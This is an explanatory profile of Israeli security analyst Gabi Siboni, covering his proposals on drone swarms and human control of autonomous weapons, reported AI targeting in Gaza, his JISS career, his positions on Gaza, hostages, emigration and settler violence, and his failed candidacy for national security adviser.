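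Siboni and Winner recommend layers of cheaper defense, including jamming, light weapons and directed energy. They also want Israel to strike the factories, storage sites, launch sites and communications relays behind a swarm, which extends Siboni's preventive approach to a new class of weapon. They want the IDF to have its own offensive swarms on land, at sea and in the air, arguing that an army that cannot operate a swarm will struggle to understand how to stop one. Every battalion- and brigade-level combat team would have its own drones and ground robots, and a new IDF body would set common standards to keep each branch from building a separate system.

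### How people can lose control without deciding to

Siboni and Winner distinguish three degrees of human control. With a human in the loop, a person approves every strike. With a human on the loop, the system performs many of the tasks itself while a person supervises and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the system selects and attacks targets on its own.

Few armies have chosen to remove people from the decision. The danger Siboni and Winner see is that an army could get there through a series of small, reasonable steps, which they call "normalization of the exception":

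1. The army introduces AI to help operators cope with too much information.
2. It shortens the time for reviewing the system's recommendations.
3. It permits the system to use force against certain predefined categories of target.
4. Under mass attack, with seconds to respond, commanders come to prefer the system that decides faster than a person can.

This sequence can unfold without anyone deciding that machines should choose whom to kill. Automation bias makes the shift easier. People tend to accept a machine's recommendation because it seems faster, more accurate and more objective than their own judgment, so an operator may approve every strike and still exercise very little control. The JISS article therefore traces the problem back to the point, well before firing, when software first marks a person or vehicle as a target and ranks it against others.

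Siboni and Winner discuss Israel's own systems only briefly. They mention a debate over using AI to nominate targets and distinguish tools that support analysts from systems with authority to use lethal force, but they name no system and describe no case. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The IDF denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examine each target independently.

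In February 2025, the Associated Press reported a translation error described by an Israeli intelligence officer. The software mistranslated an Arabic word that can mean either a payment or the grip of a grenade launcher, and the people checking the translation did not notice at first. Such an error could put someone who was only discussing money on a list of targets.

Both accounts rely on anonymous officers. If they are accurate, Israel kept a human in the loop in 2023 and 2024 but the review became less thorough, as Siboni and Winner's theory predicts. Their distinction between supporting a decision and making one would then give less protection than it appears to. They describe the shift from one to the other mainly as a danger on future battlefields, but the reports suggest that the IDF had already taken some steps in that direction.

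### Can fast swarms stay under human control?

To prevent the slide, Siboni and Winner propose a doctrine of the "responsible human in the loop". The IDF would specify what information the person has, when they must give approval, how they can stop an attack, and what responsibility follows if it goes wrong. Any system that influences the choice of targets would need legal review, reliability tests, records of its data sources and a human override. They would also bar unmanned systems from using lethal force against human beings "without effective human control".

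This rule is close to the position of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which called in May 2025 for meaningful human control over the use of force. The JISS article, however, favors Israeli doctrine and common standards among democracies, and does not call for a treaty.

In the same article, Siboni and Winner also want robots and sensors to shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it, which is hard to reconcile with their concern about human control. They acknowledge that nobody can directly control every platform in a large swarm, but argue that control becomes a formality when the operator has too little time or context to question the machine.

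Some of this conflict goes away if a person controls the mission rather than each machine. A commander could approve the target, area, duration and weapons, and leave the swarm to choose routes, keep formation and replace its losses. Siboni and Winner suggest something similar when they ask for explicit rules on what a swarm may do alone, what needs authorization and when a mission must end automatically. This could work fairly well for a fixed target, such as a missile launcher in open country.

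It works much less well for the swarms they want to send after "enemy cells". The people in these small groups may move in among civilians, be wounded or surrender after the commander has approved the attack. Siboni and Winner themselves list surrender and injury among the things a machine may fail to understand. Someone would have to check again just before the strike, which would take time.

Jamming adds to the problem. The article calls for swarms that can operate without GPS, but an enemy able to jam GPS can often also jam the link to the operator. A swarm that stops when it loses contact is easy to defeat, while one that continues and attacks people may break the rule on human control. The article does not say which option Israel should choose.

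The argument for speed fits defense better, because the need to respond in seconds arises mostly when unmanned systems attack in large numbers, and shooting down a drone kills nobody on board. Since the rule concerns lethal force against people, Israel could let machines intercept drones at full speed and still require slower decisions about attacking people. Siboni and Winner don't make this distinction. Their call for shorter "kill chains" also covers attacks by ground forces, and they reserve human oversight for "sensitive" targeting decisions without defining "sensitive".

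Their safeguards are also hard to enforce as written because they set no minimum review time and no limit on the number of targets one operator may handle. The new IDF body that would develop swarms would also set the standards for documenting human decisions, so one organization would be responsible both for making swarms effective and for recording whether people controlled them. The army needs a way to notice if control erodes gradually. It could track how often operators reject a recommendation, for instance, or plant false targets in exercises and count how many they catch.

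### Technology and the army's combat ethos

In late 2025, less than a year before he called for robots in every combat team, Siboni appears to have taken the opposite position. In an article for JISS, he blamed a focus on technology for weakening the army's combat ethos, roughly the readiness of soldiers to close with the enemy and fight.

The two positions are consistent if his complaint was about technology that replaces ground forces. October 7 supports both, because the army relied heavily on sensors along the Gaza border, lost many of them to cheap drones, and then had too few soldiers nearby. The 2026 JISS article likewise places robots within ordinary infantry and armored units and links them to a renewed emphasis on ground combat.

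Siboni and Winner list as advantages that robots can enter buildings and tunnels first and that soldiers can operate them from a distance. This will save lives, but it also gives soldiers less practice at close fighting, whose decline Siboni had complained about. The 2026 recommendations include nothing on how to train soldiers for close fighting.

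## What has Siboni done since leaving INSS in 2020?

After leaving INSS, Siboni joined JISS as a fellow, and by February 2026 he was its chief executive. He also became much better known to the Israeli public, partly as a regular panelist on Channel 14, a right-wing television station that strongly supports Netanyahu. In the spring of 2026 he was one of two front-runners for national security adviser, but the post went to someone else.

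### From senior fellow to chief executive

The political scientist Efraim Inbar founded JISS, a conservative-leaning institute, and led it until 2025. According to its press release on JNS, *Brig. Gen. (Res.) Yossi Kuperwasser to head Jerusalem Institute*, it takes a realist approach, regards the Jewish people's historic connection to the land of Israel as central to strategy, and stresses keeping Jerusalem united. JISS's *Executive Committee* lists Danny Lamm, president of the Zionist Federation of Australia, as chair of the board.

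JISS advises Israeli ministries, the intelligence agencies and the IDF. In late 2025 it held a session with the National Security Council on how Israel's security doctrine should change after the war, according to the January newsletter from JISS (2026).

Siboni was probably writing for JISS by 2022. One of his first articles there discusses the doctrine of "the current IDF Chief-of-Staff", apparently Aviv Kochavi, who left that post in January 2023. JISS now lists 86 articles by him in English, most written since October 7 and many with Erez Winner. He was a senior fellow in May 2024, and JISS (2025) still listed him as a fellow in June 2025.

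He probably became chief executive in the winter of 2025–26. His Hebrew profile at JISS did not include the title in November 2025, and his name appeared without it in the January 7 newsletter. The earliest dated use of the title is in the February 25 newsletter from JISS (2026).

Siboni did not replace Yossi Kuperwasser, a former head of research in military intelligence who succeeded Inbar in 2025. Kuperwasser signed the February newsletter as head of the institute, and his biography in JISS's *Israel Not Finished With Iran After US Airstrikes on Nuclear Sites* still listed him as director in the autumn of 2026. JISS has not explained how the two divide the work, but chief executives of Israeli nonprofits usually run the staff and budget, so Siboni probably manages the institute under Kuperwasser.

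Siboni was also a senior fellow at the Misgav Institute for National Security and Zionist Strategy by May 2024, and Segal still described him as a researcher there two years later. He is a research fellow at ICGS as well, which does not say when he started.

### Temporary military rule in Gaza

Siboni argued for military rule in Gaza in May 2024, seven months into the war. Lappin (2024) reported in *The long road to Iran* that Siboni wanted the army to govern Gaza until Israel found a suitable civilian body to take over. Israel would then keep permanent security control.

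He considered this inseparable from destroying Hamas's military infrastructure. If the army cleared a district and left, someone would have to run it, and Hamas was best placed to return. He also wanted Israel to hold the border with Egypt to stop Hamas from rearming. He told the public to expect repeated operations in the same places, as in the West Bank city of Tulkarem, where the IDF had returned dozens of times since 2002. A later JISS article proposed a provisional administration in northern Gaza, coordinated with international partners.

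The defense minister, Yoav Gallant, publicly rejected Israeli military rule the day after Lappin's article appeared. He said it would get soldiers killed, be a heavy economic burden and draw forces away from other fronts. Siboni had already dismissed such resistance from the defense establishment as unrealistic. According to Ynetnews, he later blamed Herzi Halevi, then the IDF chief of staff, for refusing responsibility for civilian affairs in Gaza and so letting Hamas continue to govern.

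Siboni's argument about the vacuum had merit. In February 2026, four months into a ceasefire, Hamas was consolidating its rule in the part of Gaza it still held, according to JISS. But he has not answered the objection about the burden of occupation, which he and Eisenkot raised themselves in 2019 when they warned that a long campaign would follow any occupation of Gaza.

The law of occupation allows an army to administer territory it has captured if it does what it can to supply the population with food and medicine. The harder legal problem is how long the occupation would last. In July 2024 the International Court of Justice advised that Israel's continued presence in the occupied Palestinian territory was unlawful and had to end as rapidly as possible. Israel rejects that opinion, but permanent security control plainly conflicts with it.

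In JISS's *Challenging the Old Defense Concepts, With Gabi Siboni*, a podcast from early 2026, Siboni estimated that changing attitudes in Gazan society would take at least a century. If the civilian body has to come from that society, "temporary" military rule could last for generations.

### Against partial hostage deals

In May 2024 negotiators were discussing the release of 20 to 30 hostages in return for a ceasefire of about six weeks. Siboni told Lappin that the IDF would have to resume fighting afterwards in worse conditions and that the remaining hostages would probably be doomed. He preferred to press Hamas until its leaders traded every hostage for safe passage out of Gaza. If that failed, he said, Israel would have to try to free them by force. By August 2025 he was saying that Israel must fight "as if there are no hostages", Ynetnews reported.

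He also argued that each concession encourages the next kidnapping. According to JISS's summary of his view, concessions may save lives in the short term but sustain terrorism over time. The best evidence for this is the 2011 exchange in which Israel released more than a thousand prisoners for one soldier, Gilad Shalit. One of those prisoners was Yahya Sinwar, who later led Hamas in Gaza and helped plan the October 7 attack.

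Half of his prediction about a partial deal came true. Israel and Hamas agreed on one in January 2025, which freed 30 living hostages, and Israel resumed the war in March. But the remaining hostages were not all doomed, since the last 20 living ones came home in October 2025 under a ceasefire brokered by US President Donald Trump.

Force alone achieved much less. The army rescued eight living hostages during the war, and in August 2024 captors murdered six others while Israeli troops were operating nearby. Those who share Siboni's view can reply that the October agreement followed an Israeli offensive in Gaza City, so military pressure may have helped produce it. Pressure from the United States and regional governments probably helped too, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

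### Emigration from Gaza

Siboni began to advocate large-scale emigration from Gaza in 2025, after Trump proposed resettling its population elsewhere. He called it the way to break the cycle of terror. After Israel's June 2025 campaign against Iran, he saw an opportunity to advance the idea with American support. JISS summarizes his argument as both humanitarian and strategic, based on the assumption that many residents would leave if given the chance.

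International law lets people leave a war zone, and keeping them there against their will would be hard to defend. But the Fourth Geneva Convention forbids an occupying power from forcibly transferring people out of the territory, whatever its motive. It permits evacuations for the population's security or for imperative military reasons, and evacuees must be able to return once the fighting in their area ends. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a transfer can be forcible even without physical force, because fear and coercive conditions can also leave people without a real choice.

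Siboni's other proposals make that test hard to pass. In the summer of 2025 he called for ending aid deliveries to areas under Hamas control, intensifying the fighting there, and evacuating Gaza's population to zones under IDF control. A family that has to leave home to eat and is then offered a move abroad is not choosing freely in any ordinary sense. Siboni's defense of siege as a lawful method of war addresses only part of this problem, since even a lawful siege may not starve civilians as a method of warfare.

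Mass emigration would also be hard to arrange, because Egypt and Jordan refused to take in Gaza's population and pressing them could endanger Israel's peace treaties with both. In May 2026 Siboni told Segal that Israel should help would-be emigrants find countries to take them, which suggests that this was still a problem more than a year after Trump's proposal. He assumed that dozens and perhaps hundreds of people were crossing into Egypt each day. Even at 200 a day, with nobody returning, two million people would take more than 27 years to leave.

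Trump's position had changed by then. Under the autumn 2025 ceasefire plan, nobody would have to leave Gaza, those who left could return, and people would be encouraged to stay. Siboni welcomed the plan as an opportunity for Israel, but in the Segal interview he still hoped Israel would carry out Trump's earlier idea.

### Denying settler violence in the West Bank

In an article with Winner, Siboni argued that settler violence does not exist as a phenomenon. According to Ynetnews, they claim that left-wing organizations and international bodies inflate incidents in the West Bank, and that the term is part of a well-funded campaign by groups such as Yesh Din and B'Tselem. JISS summarizes what appears to be the same article, from spring 2026, as describing "staged incidents" and "distorted data".

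The evidence is heavily against Siboni and Winner. The UN humanitarian office, OCHA, documented more than 260 settler attacks that caused casualties or property damage in October 2025, the most in any month since it began recording them in 2006. Siboni and Winner would presumably question those figures, and some individual reports may well be wrong or incomplete.

But Israel's security chiefs have described the same problem. Ronen Bar, then head of the Shin Bet, warned ministers in August 2024 that "Jewish terrorism" was endangering the country. A month earlier, Yehuda Fox, the departing general in charge of the West Bank, had publicly condemned violence by extremist settlers. Neither man belonged to a left-wing campaign, and both had access to Israeli intelligence. Errors in some reports could lower the count without showing that the violence is invented.

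### The 2026 book

Siboni's book *מכנען: מהשיכון לתיקון* came out in early 2026. Ynetnews translates the title as "From Canaan — From the Projects to Redemption", though the last word, *tikkun*, is closer to "repair". Canaan is the public housing neighborhood in Safed where he grew up. The book combines memoir with an argument about Israel's security.

He told Segal that the way to repair things is to return to simple things: the Jewish people have no other home, they have enemies, and the army's job is to kill those enemies. Citizenship and military service, in his view, must therefore be unconditional. One chapter, "Grandmothers of Sderot", named for an Israeli town near Gaza, credits older women like his own grandmother with giving the country part of its strength. He thinks ordinary people often understand Israel's position better than researchers, including him.

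In the same interview he accused senior officers of turning from "emissaries" into "clerks" who study diplomacy and economics and neglect the military profession. He also complained of herd thinking, saying that officers who had backed Eisenkot's multiyear plan for the army went on to back Kochavi's, which replaced it, although the two plans were opposites. He thinks the same habit led everyone to repeat before October 7 that Hamas was deterred.

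Siboni assigned the army "one hundred percent" of the responsibility for October 7. This is hard to reconcile with his remark to Segal that Israelis had all known what was happening on the Lebanese border and had decided to do nothing. Governments as well as generals make such decisions, and Netanyahu led Israel for most of those years.

### The candidacy for national security adviser

The head of Israel's National Security Council is also the prime minister's national security adviser. The council works within the Prime Minister's Office, prepares policy options and follows up on how the army and ministries carry out decisions.

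Netanyahu dismissed Tzachi Hanegbi, the head of the National Security Council, in October 2025. The two had disagreed over Israel's September strike in Qatar, according to The Jerusalem Post. Hanegbi had also opposed taking control of Gaza City because it would endanger the hostages, nearly the reverse of Siboni's position. Gil Reich then became acting head, but was due to leave on June 1, 2026.

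Ynetnews reported on April 26 that Siboni and Reuven Azar, Israel's ambassador to India and a former deputy head of the council, were leading candidates. Siboni told Segal in May, "I am a soldier of the state", and said he would come if called.

Ynetnews examined his public statements at length in its profile. During the June 2025 campaign against Iran, he had compared Netanyahu to Atlas and predicted that the prime minister would be remembered as one of the greatest modern Jewish leaders. He also said that he had "quite a bit of criticism" on other issues. An adviser needs to be able to tell a prime minister unwelcome things, and when Hanegbi was fired, Eisenkot had said that the government wanted "yes-men".

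Siboni hedged less when he attacked the Supreme Court. He recalled admiring the court as a young soldier, then losing respect for it as it took on a wider range of questions. In April 2026, while he was a candidate, he called its justices "low-grade bureaucrats" and said that none of them represented him. Judges are not supposed to represent a political camp, though his complaint that they come from too narrow a circle is common on the Israeli right.

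The same two candidates were still the frontrunners in late May. Jewish Insider's *Netanyahu’s inner security circle faces transition at pivotal wartime moment* (2026) described Siboni's friendship with Eisenkot, who was running against Netanyahu, as a significant weakness. An Israeli source told the outlet that taking the job made little sense so close to an election.

On May 31 Netanyahu chose Shmuel Ben Ezra, who had headed the Shin Bet's technology and cyber division for four years. Ben Ezra had also led the development of the Arrow 3 missile interceptor, according to i24NEWS's *Netanyahu picks new head of the National Security Council (NSC)*. The government unanimously approved the appointment a week later. Netanyahu gave no public reason for passing over Siboni. Ben Ezra had similar technical expertise and more experience running large government projects, but no comparable record as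 a television commentator.

### The dispute with Eisenkot

In February 2026 Siboni told the newspaper Maariv that some friends had cut ties with him over the years, but that his relationship with Eisenkot remained "stable and deep". By May there were signs of strain. Segal asked about Eisenkot's decision to run with Yoram Cohen, a former Shin Bet head who, Segal said, had backed refusal, the threat by thousands of reservists in 2023 to stop reporting for duty if the government went ahead with its overhaul of the courts. Siboni confirmed that Eisenkot was a friend, then said that friends of his had supported the refusal, some by failing to condemn it, and that this was unforgivable.

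The disagreement became public after the autumn election. Eisenkot, who according to Siboni had received the mandate to form a government, wrote to Netanyahu to demand caution and responsibility in security decisions until a new government took office. On November 12 Siboni told Arutz Sheva, a right-wing news outlet, that the letter was "on the verge of sedition". He said Israel's enemies would hear it, conclude that the government could not act freely and see an opportunity.

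He also denied that a transitional government differs from any other, saying "A government is a government." Such a government does keep its formal powers until a successor takes over, but Israel's Supreme Court has long held that it should show restraint on matters that can wait, while remaining free to act on urgent ones. A demand for caution is consistent with that rule and is much milder than telling officers to disobey.

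Siboni linked the October 7 attack to the public mood of 2023, when critics questioned whether Netanyahu's security decisions were legitimate. Arutz Sheva noted that he offered no evidence that one had caused the other. He declined to discuss Eisenkot's political motives.
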